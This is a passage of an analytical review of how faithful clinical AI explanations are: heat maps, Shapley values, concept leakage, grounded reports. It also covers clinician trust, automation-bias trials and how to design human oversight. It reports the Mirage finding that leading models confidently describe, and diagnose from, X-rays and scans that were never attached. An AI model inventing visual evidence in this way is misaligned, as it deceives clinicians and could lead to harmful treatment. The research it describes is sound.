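Agreement with radiologists is also the wrong target for faithfulness, because a developer can make a heat map look more like a radiologist's drawing while making it a worse account of the model. Qiu's own method multiplies the heat map by a second map, produced by a network trained without disease labels, that shows how unusual each patch looks compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The combination overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes, but of the three methods it corresponded least well to how the classifier's score changed when Qiu covered parts of the image.

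Clinicians might still find heat maps useful if implausible ones gave away wrong answers. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by dividing the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A map with 80% of its heat on a chest that fills half the image would score 1.6. They then asked how often a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one, and did the same with the model's confidence, meaning how far its score was from the cut-off. A useless signal would manage 0.5. These are the results for the better model:

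| Hospital | Heat on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false, so there were many errors to catch. The heat maps carried some information in Hanoi. But a combined warning system tuned at the training hospital performed worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them, because the relationship between plausible maps and correct findings had reversed. The study measured only how much heat fell on the chest, and another property of the maps might work better. But a false alarm is usually triggered by something real in the chest, like the steel wires, so there is little reason to expect its map to look odd.

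### Shapley values

For risk scores, the usual link is a list of variables with the credit each one gets for the prediction. Most such lists use Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the patient's variables one at a time, recording how much the prediction moves. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. For variable $i$ in a set $F$ of $n$ variables,

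$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the variables in $S$ are known. The values always add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a serious bleed within a year for an 82-year-old with a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. It has three inputs: age, creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so the two carry much the same information. This model does not use the creatinine value. It adds 3 percentage points for the patient's age and 4 for the low eGFR to the average patient's risk of 4%, giving 11%.

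A model can't run with a variable missing, so the software has to fill the gap with values from other patients. It can draw these values at random from all patients (the interventional version) or only from patients who match on the known variables (the conditional version). For simplicity, we assume that creatinine and eGFR are perfectly correlated and that neither is related to age.

| Known variables | Prediction, random patients | Prediction, matching patients |
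|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Age | 7% | 7% |
| Creatinine | 4% | 8% |
| eGFR | 8% | 8% |
| Age and creatinine | 7% | 11% |
| Age and eGFR | 11% | 11% |
| Creatinine and eGFR | 8% | 8% |
| All three | 11% | 11% |

The columns differ in the rows where the software knows creatinine but not eGFR. Patients who match on a creatinine of 1.9 all have a low eGFR, so the prediction rises even though the model never reads creatinine. With matching patients, creatinine's Shapley value is

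$$\tfrac13(8-4)+\tfrac16(11-7)+\tfrac16(8-8)+\tfrac13(11-11)=2$$

The same sum gives 2 for eGFR and 3 for age. With random patients, creatinine gets 0, eGFR 4 and age 3.

Researchers have long disagreed about which version to use. One camp, described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), recommends random patients for almost every purpose because matching treats association as cause. The other camp objects that random filling tests the model on patients who could not exist, such as someone with a creatinine of 1.9 and a normal eGFR. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data. An evidence chain should describe the model, which is a reason to use random patients. In the example, only the random version shows that the model ignored creatinine.

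That doesn't settle the matter, because training can produce many different models that make the same predictions. All four models below give this patient a risk of 11%, and they would agree on every real patient as long as creatinine and eGFR moved together:

| Model | Age | Creatinine | eGFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses eGFR | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| Uses creatinine | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Uses both equally | +3 | +2 | +2 |
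| Uses both, in opposite directions | +3 | +10 | −6 |

Using random patients, each row accurately describes its model, but a clinician who read the last one would think that poor kidney filtration protects against bleeding. This can happen in practice. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* reports that many equally good versions of its model divided the credit among variables differently, and that the weakly constrained versions tended to give related variables large, opposing weights. The study used a more strongly constrained version for its explanations. Reporting related variables as a group is a simpler precaution. In all four models above, the kidney variables together contribute +4.

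Medical papers don't always recognise the problem of correlated inputs. A clinical review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warns that credit for a prediction can be divided arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR, whereas *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* calls its ranking of risk factors "invulnerable" to correlation among them.

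An exact calculation can also require too much computation, because it covers every combination of variables. Three variables have eight combinations, but 22 have about 4.2 million. Software such as SHAP therefore usually samples the combinations, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how this sampling can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

The FDA (2024) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from up to 22 measurements, as a class II device. According to CLP's *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*, the display shows how the software used each measurement to calculate the score. Innolitics, which republishes FDA review data, lists a test of whether the SHAP values were repeatable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ten most important variables had to score above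 0.90 and the others above 0.75. All met these thresholds except temperature, which stayed above 0.5. The requirement is sensible because an explanation that changes on each run is no use in a record. But repeatable values can still mislead, since a repeatable method would give the same misleading −6 for eGFR every time.

### Models that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has written steps by design. One part of the network scores the image for named clinical concepts, and a second part predicts the output from those scores alone. The valve model could have two concepts, "metal ring in a valve position" and "steel wires in the breastbone". If it reported a valve with the ring at 0.05 and the wires at 0.97, the clinician would see that it had mistakenly relied on the wires. They could also correct a concept's score and see how the output changed.

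The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name doesn't cover. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean that wires are present, but the second part of the network can treat them differently. If one of the training hospitals specialised in valve replacement, the first part could learn to give 0.97 to X-rays that look as if they came from that hospital and 0.91 to the rest. The second part could then use the difference to predict a valve, even though the chain would list only the wires.

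Training encourages this whenever the named concepts leave out useful information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a cancer model whose concepts all describe a local biopsy. If the outcome also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model can encode signs of spread in the scores for the biopsy concepts. Checking that the concepts are accurate won't reveal this, because a score can carry extra information and still be correct, as with the score of 0.97 for wires.

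A better check compares the concept scores with the true concept labels. If the scores predict the outcome better than the true labels do, they must contain something extra. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the condition as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's version of it, $Y$ the outcome and $I$ the amount of information one gives about the other.

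*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a measure of this kind to four designs. The standard design scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs leaked about twice as much (0.098 and 0.108). The fourth scored almost zero (0.002), but only because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts. A low score therefore means little until someone has checked that the design uses its concepts to make the prediction. The comparison used one training run per design.

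Developers can also round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. The model could still pass on extra information by marking a concept wrongly, but a clinician looking at the X-ray might notice the error.

### Findings tied to marked regions

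Newer systems write a radiology report and draw a box around each finding, which links a sentence such as "metal ring over the aortic valve" to a place on the image. This makes the report much easier to check, but it doesn't work for every sentence. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) notes that some findings need several boxes, while a statement such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) has no finding to box. The same is true of "no prosthetic valve", the statement that matters most for the apixaban patient. For such statements, a chain can only list the regions the system examined, much as it would list a search of the chart that found no medicines list.

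The standard check, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the system's box and a radiologist's box by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. In *CURE*, Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) report that existing models often attach findings to the wrong region. By training a model more on the cases it handled worst, they raised the overlap score by 0.35 and cut invented findings by 18.6%.

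A box can be in the right place even if it played no part in how the model reached its finding. In *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), the model writes the coordinates of its boxes as text, just as it writes the report. The coordinates are therefore further output, like the reasons a language model gives for a dose.

Some training material has the same weakness. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to insert boxes into existing reasoning without changing the wording. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a model the correct answer, then has it describe in detail how it finds the evidence in an X-ray. A system trained on such examples may learn to place boxes correctly,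 but the examples don't show anyone using a region to reach a conclusion.

### An agent that asks for visual evidence

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, tried to make the use of evidence part of the calculation. Their agent, a small model that reads both images and text, starts with a probability that a finding is present. At each step, it can ask a separate tool for evidence, commit to its answer, abstain or stop. The tool returns a probability of its own, sometimes with a region of the image, and a fixed formula mixes the two:

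$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{evidence}}$$

If the agent starts at 0.2, the tool returns 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new probability is 0.5. If the agent never requests evidence, its final probability is the starting value. The log of requests and updates therefore accurately records how the agent reached its final probability, as with the rule-based dosing program, but it doesn't show how the tool arrived at 0.8.

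Huang and colleagues measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(p_i-g_i)^2$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the finding is present and 0.81 if it is absent, so lower is better. The agent also trained on this score, but during training it supplied the evidence probabilities itself because the tool was too slow.

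On 200 chest X-ray cases covering four findings, the score (lower is better) was 0.491 when the agent could not ask for evidence, 0.442 when it could, and 0.403 after training. The drop from 0.491 to 0.403 is the 18% improvement in the paper's abstract.

The improved agent's score of 0.403 is still far worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time without looking at an X-ray. The improvement also didn't come from visual evidence. The version that scored 0.403 received a ready-made score from another model, which Huang and colleagues call a "non-visual source". When the trained agent used the tool that analyses the image, it scored 0.499, slightly worse than with no evidence at all.

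Huang and colleagues used a masking test to check whether the agent relied on the regions it cited. In the 77 cases where the agent had adopted evidence, they covered the region it had used and ran the case again. The Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the evidence was "causally integral" to the decision.

That is too strong. Across 77 cases, 0.029 adds up to about 2.2, the same as two patients going from certain and right to certain and wrong. The paper gives no confidence interval for the change. It also doesn't report what happened to the agent when a random region of the same size was covered, and the need for that control is clear from an earlier test of the tool alone. Covering the regions that radiologists had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133, but covering random regions lowered it by 0.084. (Covering the tool's own region changed nothing, because it simply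 picked the next one.)

It is also unclear what the researchers masked. They say the 77 cases come from the version with the non-visual score, but they describe the evidence as coming from the image tool, whose main method scores the whole image without identifying a region. Masking is the right kind of test for an image-based chain, but this result is weak evidence that the agent's chain was faithful.

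### Taking the image away

A tester can check whether a model needs an image at all before asking which part of it the model used. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that developers often use in evaluations, most did so in 90% to 100% of cases. The study is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

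The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model often answered "normal", but it more often diagnosed a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails in a hospital, a model like this could return an urgent diagnosis with a full description of the evidence.

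Four models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six sets of image questions when the images were removed, and the medical sets were the easiest to answer without images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading image models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

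Withholding the image is a basic test of any image-based chain, and a hospital can run it on a commercial product. Suppose the clinician's question mentions that the 82-year-old has had heart surgery and has a clicking heartbeat. A model could infer from this text alone that a mechanical valve is likely, then describe a metal ring on the X-ray. The description may well be correct, but the clinician would count one source as two, as with the dose copied from a referral letter. If the model describes the same ring with no X-ray attached, its description is not evidence about the patient.

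The tester should ask the question exactly as usual. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, so a tester who tells the model that the image is missing will underestimate how well it can answer without one.

A model that fails the test may still use images when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three sets. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions in a microscopy set, but only from 76.0% to 67.1% on those in a general set. The model was probably using the images to answer those general questions.

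A model that passes because it detects a missing attachment may still make little use of one that is there. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) therefore also tests models with blank images, images of the wrong kind and images that look suitable but belong to another case. For the valve model, the tester could keep the question about the clicking heartbeat and attach an X-ray from someone who has never had heart surgery. A model that uses the X-ray should report that it shows no ring or wires, and that this doesn't fit the history.

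## What clinicians want from a chain and how it affects their decisions

A clinician choosing a dose will read what is on the screen rather than rerun the model with a different weight or swap in another patient's X-ray. The main evidence on what clinicians need to see comes from interviews, professional bodies and experiments with deliberately wrong advice.

### What clinicians ask for

*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 people at one NHS trust in the West Midlands of England: 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators. Sixteen of them said AI tools did not explain their output for rare conditions, the most common complaint about transparency, and 14 wanted simpler outputs. A biomedical scientist described software that flagged red blood cells as a possible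 sign of a rare anaemia without giving a reason, so staff had to investigate by hand. A doctor who could not see the logic behind an alert asked, "how do I explain that to my patient?"

Staff also wanted records they could use after something went wrong. Clinicians were concerned that the trust's process for investigating serious incidents did not use AI logs. One administrator's team logged every recommendation and whether staff followed it, then looked into repeated errors. The study covers a single trust, and 18 of the 58 people invited did not take part, so it shows the kinds of requests clinicians make but not how common each one is.

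For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who used chest X-ray software daily. The radiologists wanted a heat map, a confidence level for each finding, and an account of what the software does well and badly. Many preferred to read the X-ray themselves before switching the heat map on. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day and did not want a cluttered screen. One AI expert objected to adding even one click to a task that a doctor might do 100 times.

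One radiologist valued the heat map "because I can see what it saw". Tests of heat maps give little reason to trust them that much. An AI expert in the study said that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heat map is in the right place.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, set a stricter standard in June 2025. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that under the AMA's policy, clinical AI should normally be explainable and come with safety and efficacy data. A qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it. An independent body, such as a regulator or specialty society, should decide whether a tool is explainable, because the developer's claim isn't enough. The policy also states that explainability doesn't replace clinical trials and that trade secrets don't override a patient's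 right to transparency.

Independent judgement is the most useful part of this policy. But the independent body would have to run intervention tests as well as read the explanations, because a false explanation can be as easy to interpret and act on as a true one.

In 2026 the AMA went further and, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, will work with regulators, specialty societies and developers on a framework for attributing and validating the evidence behind AI decision support. It will also campaign for laws that make health insurers disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history of any AI tool they use to refuse coverage. These disclosures would be close to an evidence chain, but they would apply to insurers' decisions and not to the tools doctors use.

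### Liability for following or overriding the output

A clinician who accepts an AI recommendation normally remains responsible for the decision. In the UK interviews, 28 of the 40 participants thought clinicians should bear the main responsibility for outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in the UK, also expects clinicians to validate and sign off AI output.

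Under English negligence law, a doctor meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts (*Bolam*, 1957), provided that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997). A wrong choice is therefore not negligent in itself. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, for this reason, a tool's better average accuracy can't by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. In her view, that duty arises only if the hospital has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output for the patient. This is a proposal for how the law should treat AI, based on cases about other kinds of medical decision.

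In court, a doctor who followed clinical guidelines usually has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and departing from them requires an explanation. A chain that ties the apixaban dose to the drug label could help a clinician in a similar way, but it could also count against them. Suppose the chain included a warning that the chart had no current medicines list, and the clinician accepted 2.5 mg without asking the patient, who was taking ketoconazole. The record would show that the warning had been on the screen.

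Poor records can harm a hospital or developer too. A patient who sues normally has to prove that there was a breach of duty and that it caused the harm, which is difficult when the defendant holds the evidence. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information it controlled, and that this is consistent with existing case law. A hospital that deleted its AI logs after the six months required by the EU's AI Act might comply with that act but still be in a weaker position if a patient sued in England.

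Clinicians have a reason to agree with an AI tool even when they doubt it, because overriding it can mean extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and if the AI turns out to be right, the specialist could be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

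### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually test whether clinicians catch errors by giving them some wrong recommendations. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians patient cases with advice from a systematically biased AI system. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

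Wrong advice can make clinicians much less accurate even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. These were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The early correct suggestions were meant to win the radiologists' trust, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary practice.

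Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the group scored about 28 points lower on those three.

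Evidence from real clinics is limited but somewhat more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong suggestion.

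### Does displayed reasoning help?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. The first group worked without AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

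Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice don't show this clearly:

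| What radiologists saw | AI diagnosis right, explanation right | AI diagnosis right, explanation wrong | AI diagnosis wrong, explanation right | AI diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

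Radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The full reasoning did better only than the list of five diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, radiologists still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time. This didn't harm the diagnosis, but it suggests that they weren't checking the steps closely.

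Some of the improvement probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was right. But when they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that the second method drops the cases where AI support could have made the most difference. The trial supports showing radiologists the reasoning, but it is weak evidence that reasoning helps them spot a wrong diagnosis.

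### Citations can help and mislead

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied citations in CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions using retrieved guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

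Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group without citations, and the physicians had a second chance to think about every question, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources.

The results differed sharply depending on how the physicians had rated the sources:

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
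|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when no source did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. The study therefore links apparent support to deference but does not establish how much of the deference the citations caused.

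Relying on the citations was still reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the others. But it was wrong on about 7% of the supported questions, and an apparently good source makes those errors harder to catch.

An outdated hospital protocol can support the wrong dose. A clinician could read it carefully, judge correctly that it supports the answer, and still be misled. Chanda and colleagues' argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer therefore doesn't hold for patient care.

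### The time that checking takes

The CORA study was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or roughly 75 to 113 seconds each. In that time, participants had to answer the question twice and rate up to five sources in which software had highlighted the relevant sentences. Checking claims against a whole patient record takes longer. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed more than two minutes per judgement, so checking the eight claims in the example apixaban answer could take over 16 minutes. Links to the exact entries would make checking faster, but few clinicians have even five minutes to spare per prescription.

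Trials of AI assistance usually time the whole case, not the checking of the AI's answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the times from a trial with 50 physicians (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Physicians with access to a language model averaged 519 seconds per case, and those without it averaged 565 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, and it doesn't show how long the physicians spent checking the model's answers.

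None of these trials measured how often clinicians open a source when they don't have to. CORA's physicians could not continue until they had rated every source, so they probably checked more than most clinicians would in practice. A hospital could measure this by having its software log each time someone opens a citation.

Clinicians are likely to check less as a system improves. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people become less vigilant when AI rarely makes mistakes, and then miss the few that occur. Suppose one apixaban recommendation in 100 is wrong and a full check takes 16 minutes. A clinician who checked every recommendation would spend about 27 hours per error found. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, so a long chain could encourage the over-reliance it is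 supposed to prevent.

### Should proven performance be enough?

Some philosophers and clinicians think hospitals should ask for proof that a tool works and worry less about explanations. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading advocate of accuracy over explanation.

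He argues that doctors often don't know exactly why a treatment helps, and that careful testing is frequently more reliable than the theory meant to explain the result. Others on this side cite paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants, which doctors prescribe even though their mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear. If trials can justify using a drug without a known mechanism, they should also be able to justify using an AI tool that nobody can explain.

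One objection is that results from drug trials transfer better to other hospitals than results from tests of AI tools do. Blackman and Veerapen cite an AI model that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training, but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Someone who puts performance first could accept this as a reason to test AI tools locally.

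A stronger objection is that a doctor given an unexplained AI recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient it was based on. By contrast, a doctor prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder may not know how the drug works, but does know the reasons for giving it to that patient, and can reconsider if the patient is very different from the people in the trials.

A chain that shows the patient data behind a recommendation can help clinicians catch errors in the record. Suppose a trial finds that a dosing assistant gives the right dose in 99% of cases, and then a nurse types 58 kg for a patient who weighs 68 kg. The trial result is still true, but the assistant recommends 2.5 mg when this patient should get 5 mg. A clinician who sees "58 kg" next to the recommendation, and has the patient in the room, may notice the mistake.

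This is a good argument for showing the patient data, but not for showing the model's reasoning. The clinician could catch the wrong weight even if the model were a black box, as long as the screen displayed the number it received. Trials and data links also catch different mistakes, so a hospital has reason to want both. The AMA policy similarly calls for safety and efficacy data alongside explanations. Blackman and Veerapen argue against autonomous black boxes, but think a clinician can use an unexplained tool as one source of information among several. The CORA results suggest that clinicians may rely too heavily on such a tool.

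An AI's performance can also be an argument for removing the clinician from the decision. A JAMA essay of August 2026, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that when AI is consistently better than humans, human corrections are likely to make the results worse. Two trials provide some support for this. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources, while physicians with access to the model scored only two points higher. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists.

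Both trials used prepared cases with known answers. Participants did not have to notice a wrong weight or ask about a medicine missing from the chart, two of the main things a clinician can contribute. The results are therefore better evidence about diagnosing from a complete case description than about caring for the apixaban patient.

### The case against relying on clinician review

Toro-Tobon and colleagues accept that clinicians have something to contribute but object to making them the final safeguard. The US, European and World Health Organization approaches all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. This assumes that people already short of time can both care for patients and reliably detect errors in complex software. They argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without making patients safe.

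Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in The Lancet in June 2026 that human review is "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection, according to their summary as reproduced in *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They say that clinicians lack the conditions to question the software properly, and that a single reviewer who sees one patient at a time can miss harm to particular groups. For example, if a model gave too low a dose slightly more often to Black patients, each recommendation might look acceptable on its own. They want the organisations that design and use these tools to carry more of the liability, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

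The experiments support much of this criticism, although "symbolic" goes too far. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases, or about two-thirds. That makes the safeguard useful, but not strong enough to be the only one. Those physicians also had to read every source first.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price observes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to whichever clinician is in the room. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), his short-term remedy is for regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work safely without constant supervision. Duke Health's *Meaningful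 oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A chain can supply some of the knowledge, but the hospital has to provide the rest of what a reviewer needs.

### Designs that might work better

One way to limit the clinician's role is to show only what they can check at the bedside, and keep the full chain behind it. For the apixaban patient, the first screen might look like this:

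```
Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily

Age:          82 (threshold: 80 or over)
Weight:       58 kg, ward scale, 6 October (threshold: 60 kg or less)
              63 kg in January
If 61 kg:     5 mg twice daily (case rerun)
Not in chart: current medicines list, report on heart valves
```

The clinician can check whether 58 kg looks right, weigh the patient again because the January figure would change the dose, and ask about medicines and heart valves. The creatinine result, the label text and the software versions are still in the chain for anyone who needs them. This illustration follows the Thai radiologists' request for little clutter, but nobody has tested it in a trial.

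The "If 61 kg" line has to come from rerunning the model with that weight, not from the model's own prediction of what it would output. With the faulty model, the line would then show 2.5 mg, and a clinician who knew the rule could see the error.

For sources, Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that warn the clinician when the search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before the clinician changes their own answer.

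The best time to show the recommendation is less clear. Many of the Thai radiologists wanted to form their own view first, which also leaves a record of where they and the software disagreed. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most when doctors saw them before settling on a hypothesis. The best order may depend on the task. Reading an X-ray without the software first takes little extra time, whereas a doctor with no idea what is causing a rare set of symptoms may benefit from early suggestions.

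Software can also direct the clinician's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

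This trial gives more direct evidence of a benefit when the advice is wrong than the trials of reasoning or citations do, and the physicians did not have to read a longer explanation. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than a model's own mistakes, especially if all the models learned the same misconception. A green light on a wrong answer could then mislead a clinician just as a convincing citation can.

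The remaining checks suit people and programs with more time or better access than the clinician has:

| Check | Who could do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does the weight match the patient, and are any medicines missing from the chart? | Clinician | Before prescribing |
| Are the units, dates, thresholds and label edition correct? | Ordinary software | Before the screen appears |
| Do the sources support the claims? | Software, with a pharmacist reviewing a sample | Before display, with regular samples |
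| Does changing the weight change the dose as the label requires? | Hospital or independent auditor | Before purchase and after every model update |
| Do errors affect some groups of patients more than others? | Auditor with records from many patients | At regular intervals |

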